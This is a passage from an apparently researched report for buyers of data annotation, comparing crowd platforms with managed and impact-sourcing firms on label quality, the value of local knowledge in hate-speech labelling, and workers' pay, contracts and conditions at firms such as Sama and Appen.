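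- **Sorting product recalls by type of hazard:** the crowd got 50% to 60% right, and CloudFactory's staff 75% to 85%.
- **Guessing a reviewer's star rating from the text:** CloudFactory's staff got about half right. The crowd did little better than chance on bad reviews but about as well as the staff on good ones.

CloudFactory uses the study to sell its services, so a buyer should treat the exact numbers with caution. The crowd workers may also have had more incentive to rush, since doubling a fee per task still rewards speed. CloudFactory itself notes in its summary that paying by the hour instead of by the task can affect quality.

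The surgical-image studies had similar results. About 20% of the images from Mechanical Turk were spam, scribbled on just to collect the fee, while the companies produced none. The companies charged 25% to 82% of what the same work cost on Mechanical Turk, even with their checkers included. With other factors held constant, a company annotator's odds of making a severe error were about a tenth of a crowd worker's.

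The study design probably explains part of that gap. Each company annotator labelled 72 images and each crowd worker only four, so the company staff had much more time to get used to the task. The two groups also used different software. People at understand.ai, a German company that supplied the annotations, partly funded both studies, and the lead researcher had worked there. An annotation company might welcome the finding that companies beat crowds, but it had less to gain from the finding that companies' own checks often achieve little.

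All of this evidence favours managed teams over crowds, but managed teams don't necessarily hire excluded workers. No public study appears to have compared impact-sourcing firms with conventional firms on the same task. The four companies in *Quality Assured* are anonymous, so readers can't tell whether any practises impact sourcing. The closest evidence comes from the researchers behind Karya, who reported that Indian villagers were more accurate than digitisation firms.

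The advantages that iMerit and Samasource describe are available to any employer, since a conventional firm can also train people, supervise them in person and dismiss anyone who labels carelessly. Whom a firm hires could still matter if people with few other options stay longer. In the Nairobi trial, about a quarter of the people Sama hired had left by the final interview, but there is no comparable figure for a conventional firm in the city.

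If excluded workers do stay longer, the benefit to the client is probably modest on simple tasks, since the workers in Hata and colleagues' study did not become more accurate with time. The benefit would be larger on projects with complicated rules, where each departure means weeks of training a replacement. It would also depend on workers continuing to lack alternatives, so a programme that got people better jobs elsewhere would lose some of it. In a fair comparison, well-run firms of either kind would most likely produce similar labels on work their staff have trained for, but this is a guess from indirect evidence.

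### A fair test of suppliers

A buyer could compare an impact-sourcing firm with a conventional one by giving both the same order. The items should be a random sample of the buyer's real data, including hard cases. Both firms should get the same illustrated instructions, software and AI suggestions. If one firm asks a question, the buyer should send the answer to both.

The buyer's experts should set the gold labels before they see any results. Someone should then remove the suppliers' names from the files so that the experts don't know whose work they are scoring or whose objection to a gold label they are considering. The order should look ordinary, because a firm that knows it is being tested has an incentive to assign its best people. The surgical-image researchers did not tell the companies about their experiment for this reason.

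Annotators at both firms should earn the same per hour, adjusted for local prices if they work in different places. Otherwise one team may do better because it is paid more. A buyer who only wants the best value can drop this condition, but won't learn from the comparison whether hiring excluded workers affects quality.

Even with equal pay, the two firms will have different managers. A cleaner test would compare workers within one firm that hires some people because they are disadvantaged and others through ordinary recruitment. The firm would give both groups the same training and team leaders, assign items to them at random, and compare their labels before any checker reviewed them.

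Small differences take a surprisingly large test to detect. Suppose one supplier has a true error rate of 4% and the other 5%. By the usual standards, a test should have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and a 5% chance of a false alarm. The number of labels needed from each supplier is then:

7.85 × (0.04 × 0.96 + 0.05 × 0.95) ÷ 0.01² ≈ 6,700

The 7.85 comes from those two standards, and the 0.01 is the difference between the error rates. Telling a 4% error rate from an 8% one takes only about 550 labels from each supplier, so a small pilot is enough to rule out a bad supplier but not to show which of two good ones is better.

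The formula assumes that every label is independent, but one person's labels tend to be right or wrong together. Beck and colleagues allowed for a similar problem by multiplying their sample by 1.25, which here would mean about 8,400 labels. The multiplier grows with the number of labels per person. If each annotator does 200 labels and the correlation between one person's errors is 0.01, the multiplier is 1 + 199 × 0.01, or about 3, and the test needs about 20,000 labels from each supplier. A buyer can reduce the number of labels needed by spreading the work over more annotators, or by having both suppliers label the same items and comparing the results item by item.

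Finally, the buyer should compare what a correct label costs after repairs. Suppose one supplier charges $0.05 a label and gets 8% wrong, while another charges $0.06 and gets 3% wrong. If the client pays $0.40 to fix each error, the costs are:

- **Cheaper supplier:** $0.05 + 0.08 × $0.40 = $0.082
- **Dearer supplier:** $0.06 + 0.03 × $0.40 = $0.072

The supplier with the higher price costs 12% less overall once repairs are included. The two would cost the same if a repair cost $0.20, and below that the lower-priced supplier would cost less. The calculation leaves out the cost of finding the errors. If the client checks every label from both suppliers, this adds the same amount to each total and doesn't change which supplier is cheaper overall. If the client comes to trust the more accurate supplier and checks only a sample of its work, the difference in cost grows.

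## When local expertise improves the labels

A conventional firm can copy another firm's training and supervision, but it can't easily copy what people know from growing up somewhere. Wang and colleagues write that firms such as iMerit, CloudFactory and Samasource prioritize "developing local expertise". This can mean skills that local workers build on the job, such as drawing tight outlines or using the shortcuts in an annotation program. It can also mean knowledge they already have from their language, home or health, such as what an insult implies or what a field of young millet looks like.

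Local knowledge, unlike annotation skill, gives a client a reason to want workers from a particular place. A firm can teach outlining equally well in Manila and Nairobi, but it can't teach Nairobi slang in a few days. The term "local expertise" is therefore misleading when it also covers the skill. How much local knowledge matters depends on the task.

| Task | What a local may know | Likely benefit |
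|---|---|---|
| Outlining cars on foreign roads | Very little | Little or none |
| Classifying vehicles on nearby roads | Unusual local vehicles and their uses | Some, for rare types |
| Naming crops in field or satellite images | What farmers there plant, and how it looks in each month | Large, for someone from that farming area |
| Transcribing accented speech | Pronunciation, names and places | Large |
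| Judging slang or hate speech | Insults, jokes and current politics | Large |
| Recording atypical speech | The speech itself | Essential |

Most comparisons of insiders with outsiders concern offensive language, so the rows on crops and accents rest more on common sense than on experiments.

Local expertise is usually a reason to hire locally, but not specifically to hire excluded workers. A Nairobi graduate may know the city's slang as well as a school-leaver does. It is a reason to hire excluded workers when the knowledge belongs mainly to people with poor job prospects, such as smallholders who can recognise a crop disease. A firm that gradually hires more graduates instead may lose some of this knowledge without noticing.

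For many languages, the client has little choice but to use native speakers. Muhammad, Abdulmumin and colleagues (2025), in *AfriHate*, collected tweets in 15 African languages to be marked as hateful, abusive or neutral. The crowd platforms Mechanical Turk and Prolific did not have the annotators the project needed, so the researchers trained native speakers and put one in charge of quality for each language. Someone who can't read Tigrinya could hardly have labelled the Tigrinya tweets, but the project didn't measure how much better the native speakers were, because no outsiders labelled the same tweets.

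### Insiders and outsiders on the same posts

The value of local knowledge is less obvious when everyone can read the text. Lee, Jung and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Cross-Cultural Differences in English Hate Speech Annotations*, asked people in Australia, Britain, Singapore, South Africa and the United States to label the same 1,580 English posts as hate speech or not. Five people in each country labelled each post, and the majority view became that country's label. All five countries agreed on only 56.2% of the posts. Australia and Britain agreed most often, on 83.7%, and Singapore and South Africa least often, on 74.0%.

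Individuals also disagree, whatever their nationality. When Lee and colleagues drew two groups of five at random from the 25 people who had labelled each post, the groups disagreed on about 19% of posts, compared with an average of about 21% between two countries. The mix of nationalities in the random groups explains some of their disagreement, but much of it must come from ordinary differences between people. Recruitment may also matter, since Singapore's labels differed most from the others and it was the only country whose annotators came from a platform called Tictag.

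The best evidence of local knowledge comes from a third answer, "I don't know". The table shows how often people in three of the countries chose it.

| Annotators from | Australian posts | British posts | South African posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | 4.8% | 5.8% | 14.0% |
| Britain | 7.5% | 5.0% | 12.5% |
| South Africa | 8.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |

Each group was most certain about posts from its own country. The true gaps in understanding may be larger than this suggests, because the instructions encouraged people to choose "hate" or "non-hate" if they could, and some will have misread a post without realising it.

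People also differ in how readily they admit that they don't understand. In *D3CODE*, Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2024) had 4,309 people in 21 countries rate English social media comments for offensiveness. People in North America, Western Europe, Australia and New Zealand said they didn't understand about 6% of the comments, compared with about 2% for people in sub-Saharan Africa and East Asia. The Africans and East Asians probably didn't understand the English better. But a greater willingness to admit confusion can't explain Lee and colleagues' table, in which Australians were more confused than South Africans by South African posts and less confused by Australian ones.

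Davani and colleagues' ratings also show how much people from the same region disagree. On a chance-corrected measure similar to kappa, agreement was 0.14 among North Americans and 0.11 between North Americans and people from other regions. Agreement was bound to be low, because the researchers had picked half of the 4,554 comments for being divisive. Even so, where a person lived did little to predict how they would rate a particular comment.

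A person can also be an insider by belonging to the group that a post is about. For *ModelCitizens*, Suvarna, Chance and colleagues (2025) recruited 828 people in the United States to rate machine-written posts about eight groups, including Muslims, women, and Black and Jewish people. Three members of the group and three outsiders rated each post. Insiders and outsiders disagreed on 27.5% of posts, and outsiders were generally more likely to call a post toxic. But on posts about Asians, outsiders more often missed harm that Asian annotators saw.

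*Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (2025) compares how insiders and outsiders labelled emotion in 875 texts for a study of African American English. Insiders saw more emotion in general, but outsiders saw more disgust in the tweets with the most dialect. Agreement across all annotators was low, with a kappa of 0.32.

Training on local data can greatly improve the finished AI system. *NaijaHate* (Tonneau, Quinta de Castro and colleagues, 2024) tested systems that rank tweets by how likely they are to be hateful, where a perfect ranking scores 100%. A system trained on American posts scored 84% on similar posts but 0.6% on a random sample of Nigerian tweets. Only 0.16% of those tweets were hateful, so a random ranking would have scored about 0.16%. The best system trained on the study's own Nigerian data scored 34%.

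The improvement cannot be credited entirely to the Nigerian annotators, because the tweets changed along with the people labelling them. Systems trained on two earlier, narrower collections of Nigerian tweets scored only 3.3% and 1.9%, which suggests that the range of tweets mattered a great deal. To isolate the annotators' contribution, the researchers would have needed to have Americans label the same tweets and then train one system on each set of labels.

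### Telling a better label from a different one

None of these comparisons shows that the insiders' labels were more correct. Davani and colleagues decline to call any culture's labels more "correct" than another's. Suvarna and colleagues chose to treat the insiders' label as the right answer. Their system beat the best rival by 5.5% at predicting those labels, which shows that it had learned the insiders' views but doesn't show whether those views were right.

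Labels for some tasks can be checked against facts. Someone can visit a field to see whether it contains millet or sorghum. A speaker can confirm what she said, and the writer of a tweet may be willing to say whether he was angry. If local annotators match these answers more often than outsiders do, their labels are more accurate in the ordinary sense.

Offence is harder because the right answer depends on the question. Suvarna and colleagues asked whether a post would be toxic to the group it was about. This is partly a question of fact, which a researcher could check by asking a larger, fresh sample of the group. If raters are asked only whether something is offensive, there may be no single right answer. One comment in Davani and colleagues' collection complained about transgender athletes. Most raters in the Arab countries and North America found it offensive, while most in Western Europe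 and sub-Saharan Africa did not, a disagreement that facts about local usage would not settle.

A buyer can run a short experiment to learn whether outsiders and locals label posts differently because the outsiders lack local knowledge or because the two groups have different values. Outsiders label a set of posts, read a note explaining the local terms and references, and label the posts again. If their new labels match the locals', they had lacked information. If they still disagree, the two groups probably have different standards, and the buyer has to decide whose standard the product should follow.

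This experiment could also weaken the case for a local workforce. If a page of notes closes the gap, the client needs only a few locals to write it and can send the labelling anywhere. Notes work less well for slang that changes every month, since they would always be out of date. Extra information doesn't always reduce disagreement either. When Suvarna and colleagues added an invented conversation around each post, disagreement fell for posts about Asian and Black people but rose for the other six groups.

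The buyer also has to decide how local the annotators need to be. Muhammad and colleagues point out that *aboki* means "friend" in northern Nigeria but can be an insult in the south, so a Nigerian from the wrong region could mislabel it. The Indonesian annotators for *SEAHateCheck* (2026), a set of test sentences in Southeast Asian languages, disagreed over *dan*, an ordinary word for "and", which sounded too formal in Jakarta but not in Surabaya. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026) makes a similar point about slurs that some members of a community have reclaimed but others may still find hateful.

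### How the client's instructions override local knowledge

Annotators may have to give an answer they know is wrong, because the client decides what each label means. For *Between Subjectivity and Imposition*, Miceli, Schuessler and Yang spent several weeks in 2019 at the impact-sourcing firms in Buenos Aires and Sofia. At the Argentine firm, annotators took doubts to a reviewer, who could pass them to the team leader. From there, doubts could go to a quality analyst and finally to the client. Annotators rarely settled questions among themselves.

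In one project, the Argentine team had the unusual freedom to choose its own categories. A large local company that was trying out several suppliers asked the team to count and classify the vehicles in video from a gas station. The team began with cars, buses, trucks, motorcycles and vans, soon added pick-ups and SUVs, and debated whether ambulances needed a separate class. It was competing for a contract, and the quality analyst described its method as "We try to guess what the client would value the most," although the workers were from Buenos Aires and might have known which differences between local vehicles mattered.

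In one project at the firm in Sofia, the instructions left almost no room for judgement. A Bulgarian client wanted the faces in mobile phone photographs sorted by sex, age and ethnicity. The ethnic categories were Caucasian, Chinese, Indian, Japanese, Korean, Latino and Afroamerican. The annotators came from the Middle East, but the list had no category for Middle Eastern people. The annotator who managed the project said nobody had asked him about it, and he found the categories easy. An intern at the firm thought that the language barrier made such issues hard to discuss, and that clients might prefer a supplier that didn't ask too many questions.

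Managers and clients may ignore annotators who do speak up. The Indian annotator whose client wanted dry grass separated from gravel pointed out that the distinction was useless behind a fence, where a self-driving car would never go. His managers dismissed this as laziness. Only one of the 25 annotators Wang and colleagues interviewed reported that a client had adopted a suggestion, for a magnifying-glass icon in the software.

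Clients have some good reasons for keeping control. They know what the product is for, and they may need several suppliers to label in the same way. Miceli and colleagues found that many annotators, especially in Sofia, knew little about how developers use labelled data to build AI systems. An annotator who doesn't know the purpose can easily propose a change that seems sensible but makes the data less useful. A client who wants good suggestions should first explain what the labels are for.

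Local knowledge can also get lost before or after labelling. According to *Think Outside the Data* (2025), software often misidentifies less widely supported languages, so posts go to moderators who can't read them. Tamil researchers lost time and money checking by hand which posts were in Tamil. After labelling, majority voting can remove what a local annotator noticed. If one of three annotators recognises a coded insult and the other two don't, the final label will be "harmless". *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) reports that three later fixes failed to restore a system's accuracy on disputed posts, and argues that the affected communities need to take part in the labelling itself. A client should at least keep each annotator's label, as Muhammad and colleagues did, so that someone can review disagreements later.

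### Letting annotators change the guidelines

The simplest way to use local knowledge is to ask for it before labelling starts. Muhammad and colleagues asked native speakers for words that might help find hateful tweets. They also had social media influencers share an anonymous form with their followers, which brought in words from a wider range of people. A pilot then showed that most of the Hausa tweets they had found were harmless, partly because words such as *aboki* mean different things in different regions. So they had annotators pick out likely hateful or abusive tweets first, so that the final collection would contain enough.

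Annotators can find faults in the material by discussing it during or after labelling. For SEAHateCheck, annotators reviewed the groups of sentences they had disagreed on most or flagged as odd. The Indonesian annotators found sentences translated word for word from English, insults that made no sense in Indonesian and phrasing too formal for social media. An outsider checking only the labels would probably have blamed the annotators for these disagreements. Holding the discussion after a small trial batch would have been better still, because there would have been time to fix the sentences.

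Local researchers interviewed for *Think Outside the Data* had linguists, activists and members of affected communities help write their guidelines. In India, for example, they needed people who understood how caste, religion and gender combine in an insult. Many helped for free, which was hard to keep up over a large project. A client who wants this advice regularly should budget for it.

These projects show that annotators can find real faults in a client's material, but not how much the final labels improve, because none of them compared a team that could change the guidelines with one that couldn't. Relying on annotators' own judgement can also make labels less consistent. Tonneau and colleagues told their four annotators to follow long guidelines strictly. The annotators came from four ethnic groups, yet all three people who labelled a tweet agreed 90% of the time, with a chance-corrected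 score of 0.7. Lee and colleagues, who asked people to judge from their own cultural perspective, got scores of 0.34 to 0.46 within each country. The two studies used different posts, so the instructions can't explain the whole gap, but strict rules probably helped.

A workable compromise is to let annotators propose changes to the labeling rules. The annotator attaches a few examples, colleagues from other backgrounds comment, and a local lead and the client accept or reject the change within a day or two. If they accept it, the team corrects earlier labeling errors caused by the old rule. Everyone still follows the same rules, as in a strict system, but a bad rule doesn't stay in place for the whole project.

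### One phrase and three annotators

Suppose people in one Nairobi neighbourhood have begun to call families from another ethnic group "visitors", and a client wants to detect abuse in comments from the city. Forty of the comments contain a Swahili phrase that means "time for the visitors to go home". Thirty of these are warnings to those families to leave, and the other ten are about actual guests. Under the client's guideline, a comment is abusive only if it contains a swear word, threatens violence or names an ethnic group.

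An outsider who looks up the words marks all 40 comments as acceptable. A local annotator recognises the 30 warnings, but under the guideline she has to mark them as acceptable too. If she marks them as abusive, a checker will send them back.

Now suppose the local can propose a change to the guideline. She shows the client five of the comments and explains what they mean. The client agrees that a coded name for an ethnic group should count as naming the group, and adds two of the comments to the guideline as examples, along with one about real guests. The annotator then catches 28 of the 30 warnings and wrongly marks one of the ten harmless comments.

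| Annotator | Marked abusive | Wrong by Nairobi usage | Wrong by the client's original gold labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider | 0 | 30 | 0 |
| Local bound by the guideline | 0 | 30 | 0 |
| Local allowed to amend it | 29 | 3 | 29 |

The outsider and the bound local produce identical labels, so a client who hires locals without letting them change anything gets no benefit from their knowledge of this phrase. The client may never find out, because the gold labels were set under the old guideline. The last column shows that the two annotators who missed every warning have perfect scores against those labels, while the best annotator has the worst score. The client has to correct the gold labels along with the guideline.

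The client might have a reason to refuse, such as a legal definition of abuse that doesn't cover coded language. The annotator can then give the label that the guideline requires and add a separate mark for "abusive in local use". The client should also ask more than one local, because a member of the threatened group may see warnings in innocent comments, and someone who wants the families gone may deny that the phrase means anything.

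### Local hiring for generic work

A firm may hire locally because wages are low and then give people work that uses none of their local knowledge. This is clearly true of some projects. Refugees in Bulgaria outlined damage on cars for a Spanish client. Most of the Indian annotators in Wang and colleagues' study labelled images for self-driving cars, and one said she had really enjoyed a video project because she got to see snow. People unfamiliar with snow can learn to label it, but the work doesn't draw on what they know about where they live.

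Working for clients in the same country doesn't remove the problem. Most clients of the Buenos Aires firm were large local or regional companies, which gave its staff some chance to use what they knew. When the firm began expanding into Brazil and other foreign markets, it had to teach its staff Portuguese and English. That training was useful, but it included teaching a language that Brazilians already spoke.

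The objection refutes a firm's claim that local expertise improves its generic outlining. It doesn't refute the claim that the job helps the worker, since a salary is worth the same whether the cars being outlined are in Nairobi or Madrid. For generic work, an impact-sourcing firm has to compete on accuracy, price and reliability like any other supplier. A buyer can test a claim of local expertise by asking where the data and the annotators come from, and which guideline changes the annotators proposed in the past year. If the firm can't name any change that a client accepted, its annotators may still know a great deal, but the client probably isn't benefiting much from it.

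Some firms may be overlooking knowledge they could sell. The annotators in Sofia had no special understanding of Spanish cars, but several spoke Arabic, a much rarer skill in Bulgaria than drawing outlines. In the car project, the firm used their Arabic only to explain the client's instructions. They could also have transcribed Arabic speech or judged Arabic comments, if the firm had found a client who needed this work and matched each annotator to a dialect they knew.

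## Setting pay, contracts and working conditions

Even generic outlining can be a good job if it lasts and pays enough to live on. Sama promised its workers a living wage and secure, dignified work. In 2023 and 2025, outside researchers checked whether it had kept those promises.

### How the Anker method sets a living wage

A legal minimum wage can be too low to live on. A living wage is an estimate of what a worker needs, and Sama said it used the Anker method to make that estimate. Researchers price the food, housing, schooling, health care, transport and other essentials that a family in one place needs for a decent basic life. They add a margin for emergencies, then divide the total by the number of full-time earners in a typical family:

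living wage = (food + housing + other essentials + margin) ÷ full-time earners

Suppose a family of four needs 18,000 shillings a month for food and 24,000 for everything else, and has the equivalent of 1.6 full-time earners. The living wage is 42,000 ÷ 1.6, or 26,250 shillings. If a firm leaves out 8,000 shillings of food for the children, the result falls by 19%, to 21,250 shillings.

Those numbers are invented, but Fairwork (2025) found the same omission in Sama's version of the method, which left dependents out of food costs even though food is usually a poor household's largest expense. Fairwork is a research project based in Oxford and Berlin that rates companies on how they treat workers. A buyer told that a supplier pays a living wage should ask what family size, number of earners and food budget the figure assumes.

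### Sama's pay against its own benchmark

Sama's benchmark for Kenya in 2022 was 27,469 shillings a month, or about $201. In spring 2023, Muldoon and colleagues, working with Fairwork, asked workers there what they earned before bonuses.

| Monthly base pay in Kenya (shillings) | Evidence | Compared with the benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| 28,000 | One worker's statement | 2% above |
| 23,805 | A payslip the researchers verified | 13% below |
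| 20,000 | One worker's statement about newcomers' pay | 27% below |

In Uganda, workers on the lowest pay scale reported earning between 620,000 and 800,000 Ugandan shillings. Sama's benchmark for Gulu was 819,495 shillings, so their pay was 2% to 24% below it.

A handful of salaries is not enough to determine how many people Sama underpaid, but its managers did not deny the gap between salaries and the living wage. One senior manager called the living wage a benchmark and said that everyone reached it once the company counted benefits, average bonuses and performance incentives. Management also blamed inflation, which Sama calculated had raised Kenya's living wage by 14.3% in 2022. A senior employee said the company liked to use the flexibility in the numbers to pay "a little bit below".

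The manager's reply has some merit, since benefits such as health insurance are worth money. But the worker on 23,805 shillings would have needed extras worth 15% of base pay every month, and she can lose a performance bonus in any month when she falls ill or moves to a harder project. A promise that includes bonuses is even weaker at firms where bonuses make up much of workers' pay. GIZ's *Invisible Workers, Visible Harms* (2026), a report for the German development agency, describes workers whose bonuses made up 50% to 70% of their total pay.

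Sama's managers also pointed out that competitors paid less. One put Sama's wages 10% to 15% above the local market, and another said Sama aimed to pay 20% above it for entry-level jobs. Workers who had been at other outsourcing firms agreed that Sama was among the better employers. If 23,805 shillings was 10% to 20% above the market, competitors were paying roughly 19,800 to 21,600, which is 21% to 28% below Sama's benchmark. A firm can therefore be one of the best-paying local employers without paying a living wage. The earnings gain in the Nairobi trial has the same limitation, because it compares a Sama job with people's alternatives rather than with what a family needs.

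Workers' accounts were mixed. Some had paid off debts, bought small assets or returned to studying, and many supported parents and siblings. Others took out high-interest loans to get through the month, and one said their whole salary that month would go on repayments.

Raising the 23,805-shilling salary to the benchmark would have cost Sama 3,664 shillings a month, or about $0.14 an hour over a 45-hour week. In September 2023 the company promised to raise everyone's base pay to a living wage, with increases of up to 15%. A 15% increase would have brought this worker's salary to about the 2022 benchmark. Someone earning 20,000 shillings would have needed 37%, so either very few people earned that little by then or the promised increase was too small for them.

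A living wage also has to keep up with prices. Sama raised its lowest salary in Kenya from 30,120 shillings to 30,805 in August 2025. Until that month, its lowest salaries in Uganda matched the benchmarks it had calculated for 2022. Even after the increases, Fairwork judged that pay in both countries was below independent estimates of what a worker with dependents needed.

### Short contracts and the unpaid bench

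Senior managers told Muldoon and colleagues that most employees might be on yearly contracts. Most of the workers the researchers interviewed had contracts of one or three months, and a few contracts lasted only a week. One person, interviewed on a Friday, had no contract for the following week. According to *Fairwork AI Ratings 2023*, a companion report on the same fieldwork (Cant, Ustek Spilda and colleagues, 2023), top managers said they had not known how common one-month contracts were.

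When a project shrank or ended, Sama put workers on "the bench", where they waited unpaid for another project, some for months. Managers estimated that about 1,000 people were on the bench at any time, compared with 2,000 to 4,000 working.

Monthly pay figures don't show how months without pay reduce a worker's annual income. Someone who earns the benchmark of 27,469 shillings a month for nine months and nothing for three averages 20,602 a month over the year, 25% below the benchmark. A buyer should therefore ask what workers earned over the past twelve months, including any months when they earned nothing.

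The bench lets a firm take on large, short projects without paying workers between them, so the workers bear the risk that clients will order less work. The firm could share that risk by paying part of their salary while they wait. If workers spend a tenth of the year on the bench, giving them half pay adds about 5.6% to the wage bill (0.05 ÷ 0.90). If they spend three months there, it adds about 17%. The firm would have to build this into its prices, and it would then have a reason to keep the gaps between projects short.

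Short contracts also let managers get rid of people without dismissing them. An annotator who had fallen behind had to catch up before the contract ended or risk not getting another. Workers described colleagues skipping lunch and working extra hours to stay off the list of people to be benched.

### Unpaid hours and constant monitoring

The normal working day ran from 8am to 6pm with an hour of breaks, five days a week, and many people travelled one or two hours each way. Software recorded whether each annotator was working, idle, on another website, in training or in the bathroom. According to workers, team leaders could keep anyone who missed the day's target for an extra unpaid hour, and could ask anyone who had a bad week to work five or six unpaid hours on Saturday. People who kept missing targets went on an improvement plan and could lose their jobs in six weeks.

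Unpaid overtime undermines a living wage, because a living wage is calculated for a standard working week. An annotator paid for 45 hours who worked an extra hour each weekday and six hours on Saturday would work 56 hours, cutting her hourly pay by about a fifth.

Targets could also rise over time. One woman in Gulu started on a project in 2019 with a target of 500 tasks a day. By 2023 the target was 800, and she had been working seven days a week for more than a year because of the client's demands. She told Cant and colleagues about back and wrist pain, eye trouble and blackouts.

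### Harassment and lost maternity leave

Managers who control contracts can abuse that power. Workers at two centres said that managers pressed female employees for sex, as well as applicants. Some women came to believe that a relationship with a manager was the only way to keep their job, and workers said that people kept quiet for fear of losing their jobs. Muldoon and colleagues held follow-up interviews but could not establish how many managers were involved.

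Sama offered three months' paid maternity leave. Workers said that managers sometimes put pregnant women on the bench shortly before the due date so the company would not have to pay for it. One worker said this had happened to five to seven of her friends. Because the benefit depended on having a contract at the time, it offered little protection to workers whose managers could let their contracts lapse beforehand.

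### What the 46 interviews can show

Sama arranged most of the 46 interviews, at two centres in Nairobi and one in Gulu, and some workers said that managers had picked them personally, which would tend to make the accounts more favourable. The researchers also found workers independently, including some who had lost their jobs in the Meta moderation team or during attempts to form a union and had more reason than most to be angry. Complaints about contracts, overtime and the bench were so common that selection is unlikely to explain them all. But the study can't show what share of staff worked unpaid hours or how long the average person spent on the bench.

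The researchers also didn't collect systematic data from other firms. Workers who had worked elsewhere said that conditions there were similar or worse, which is useful but anecdotal evidence. The fieldwork therefore shows serious faults at one impact-sourcing firm, but can't show whether impact sourcing caused them. Impact sourcing may have made the faults easier to get away with, because Sama deliberately hired people with few alternatives and had thousands of others waiting to replace them.

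### Five principles and ten points

Fairwork scores annotation companies on five principles, each worth two points. A company can earn the second point only if it has earned the first.

| Principle | First point | Second point |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | At least the minimum wage for all hours, paid on time | A living wage |
| Conditions | Protection from strain, injury and traumatic material | Paid leave, and help with health care where the state doesn't provide it |
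| Contracts | A clear contract that can last as long as the project | The option of a permanent job after three years, and severance pay |
| Management | No bullying or retaliation, and a right to appeal | Limited monitoring, and explanations of automated decisions |
| Representation | Freedom to organise, and a written offer to bargain | Recognition of a union, or a real say in running the company |

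Fairwork gives a point only when it has enough evidence, so a missing point doesn't prove that the company broke the standard.

Sama had invited the assessment and scored 0 in August 2023. It then sent more evidence and agreed to 24 changes, and by December it had 5 points: two for pay, two for conditions and one for contracts. Besides the pay rise, Sama limited the working week to 45 hours, or 58 with overtime, and began to phase out its screen-monitoring software. It let pregnant women notify the company without going through their manager, and started a campaign against harassment. It also promised contracts of at least a year on long projects, except where the client could end or shrink the work early.

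Fairwork had awarded some of those points for promises. In its 2025 assessment, it counted only what had happened in practice, and Sama's score fell to 3. Fairwork could not confirm seven of the 24 changes. One-year contracts had not become the default, nobody had a permanent contract, and workers still went unpaid between projects. Compulsory meetings, corrections and wellness sessions could fall outside paid hours until Sama changed its overtime policy during the assessment.

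The lower score doesn't show that conditions had got worse. Sama refused access to its offices and would not allow a company-wide survey, so Fairwork interviewed 32 workers found through unions, worker organisations and social media. They may have been less happy than those Sama had chosen two years earlier. Some conditions had clearly improved, since contracts now lasted as long as the project and the screen-monitoring software had gone. It is safer to conclude that the 5 in 2023 was too generous. A buyer who sees a score like this should ask how many of the points depend on future changes.

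### Impact-sourcing firms, conventional firms and crowd platforms

Humans in the Loop, the impact-sourcing firm that finds work for refugees and people in conflict zones, did better, scoring 6 out of 10 in *Fairwork AI Ratings 2024/5* (Alyanak, Brittain and colleagues, 2025). It has about 125 active annotators in an average quarter, mostly in Syria and Bulgaria. All are freelancers, and those outside Bulgaria get their work through partner organisations.

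Humans in the Loop's minimum rate was €4 an hour, but bank charges, currency conversion and taxes took up to 40% of it in some places, which could leave workers with as little as €2.40. The firm raised the rate to €5 and capped partners' deductions for bank and similar fees at 10%, so workers should now receive at least €4.50 before tax. Every quarter it also asks at least a tenth of its workers how much they received. Any client that buys through subcontractors could copy this check cheaply.

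Yet these annotators have no paid leave and no guarantee of work. Humans in the Loop earned both points for pay because Fairwork looks at the hourly rate, but an hourly living wage supports a family only if the annotator gets enough hours. An annotator who works ten hours a week at €5 an hour earns about €217 a month, and earns nothing in a month without a project. A full-time job at Sama could easily have provided a steadier income, despite Sama's lower score.

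Appen, a large annotation company that began in Australia, is the best conventional firm for comparison. Fairwork (2025) gave 4 points to its centre near Manila, where about 1,400 people did data work. Basic pay was about 644 pesos a day, 15% above the legal minimum, but Appen could not show that it paid a living wage. Of the 129 workers who answered a survey, 57% worried about covering their living costs always or most of the time, and one in five struggled to meet their targets.

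| Points for | Sama, 2023 | Sama, 2025 | Humans in the Loop | Appen, Philippines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Conditions | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Contracts | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Management | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Representation | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| **Total** | **5** | **3** | **6** | **4** |

The conventional firm scores between the two impact-sourcing firms, but three companies are too few to rank the two types of firm. The evidence also varied by company, as Appen hosted a site visit and advertised the survey to its staff, while the score for Humans in the Loop is based on 19 survey responses and six interviews. Appen's score covers only one office, but most of the roughly one million people it describes as its workforce are freelancers on crowd platforms.

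Alyanak and colleagues also reviewed 116 outsourcing companies that do annotation or content moderation, using company websites, LinkedIn and business databases to record what each company did and where. Nineteen of them, or 16%, described themselves as impact sourcing or ethical outsourcing companies. The review has no figures on pay or contracts, so it doesn't show whether those 19 treat workers better than the other 97.

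Crowd platforms generally look worse. Fairwork (2023) scored 15 of them against a separate set of principles for online platforms. Three platforms got 5 points, none of the others got more than 3, and four got 0. The Global Recruiter reports that in a later Fairwork survey of more than 750 platform workers, 31% had at some point not been paid for work and 38% had been paid late. By contrast, Fairwork found that Sama paid reliably and on time in 2025, and that Appen's Philippine centre generally did too. Reliable payment is probably the clearest advantage of an office job, whichever kind of company provides it.

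The GIZ report supports this broad ordering. The Aapti Institute, an Indian research organisation, based the report on 38 expert interviews, three regional consultations and existing research. The institute found that outsourcing companies offer slightly more stability than platforms, and that people who share an office can support each other and organise more easily, but work under closer supervision. Some firms in the Philippines cancelled a whole team's days off when one member missed a target, which led colleagues to enforce targets on each other.

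GIZ does not compare impact-sourcing firms with conventional ones. Many of the experts were labour organisers, researchers and journalists, who know what can go wrong but have less reason to study workplaces with few problems. The report is therefore better evidence of what kinds of harm occur than of how often. It also draws on the Sama fieldwork, and GIZ helps to fund Fairwork, so agreement among these studies is not fully independent confirmation.

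This evidence gives a buyer good reason to prefer an employer to a crowd platform, but it does not justify assuming that an impact-sourcing firm offers better conditions than a conventional one. The impact-sourcing label is a weaker guide to conditions than whether the firm pays people between projects and whether it lets them bring an outside representative to a meeting about losing their job, neither of which Sama did.

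### Disturbing and private material

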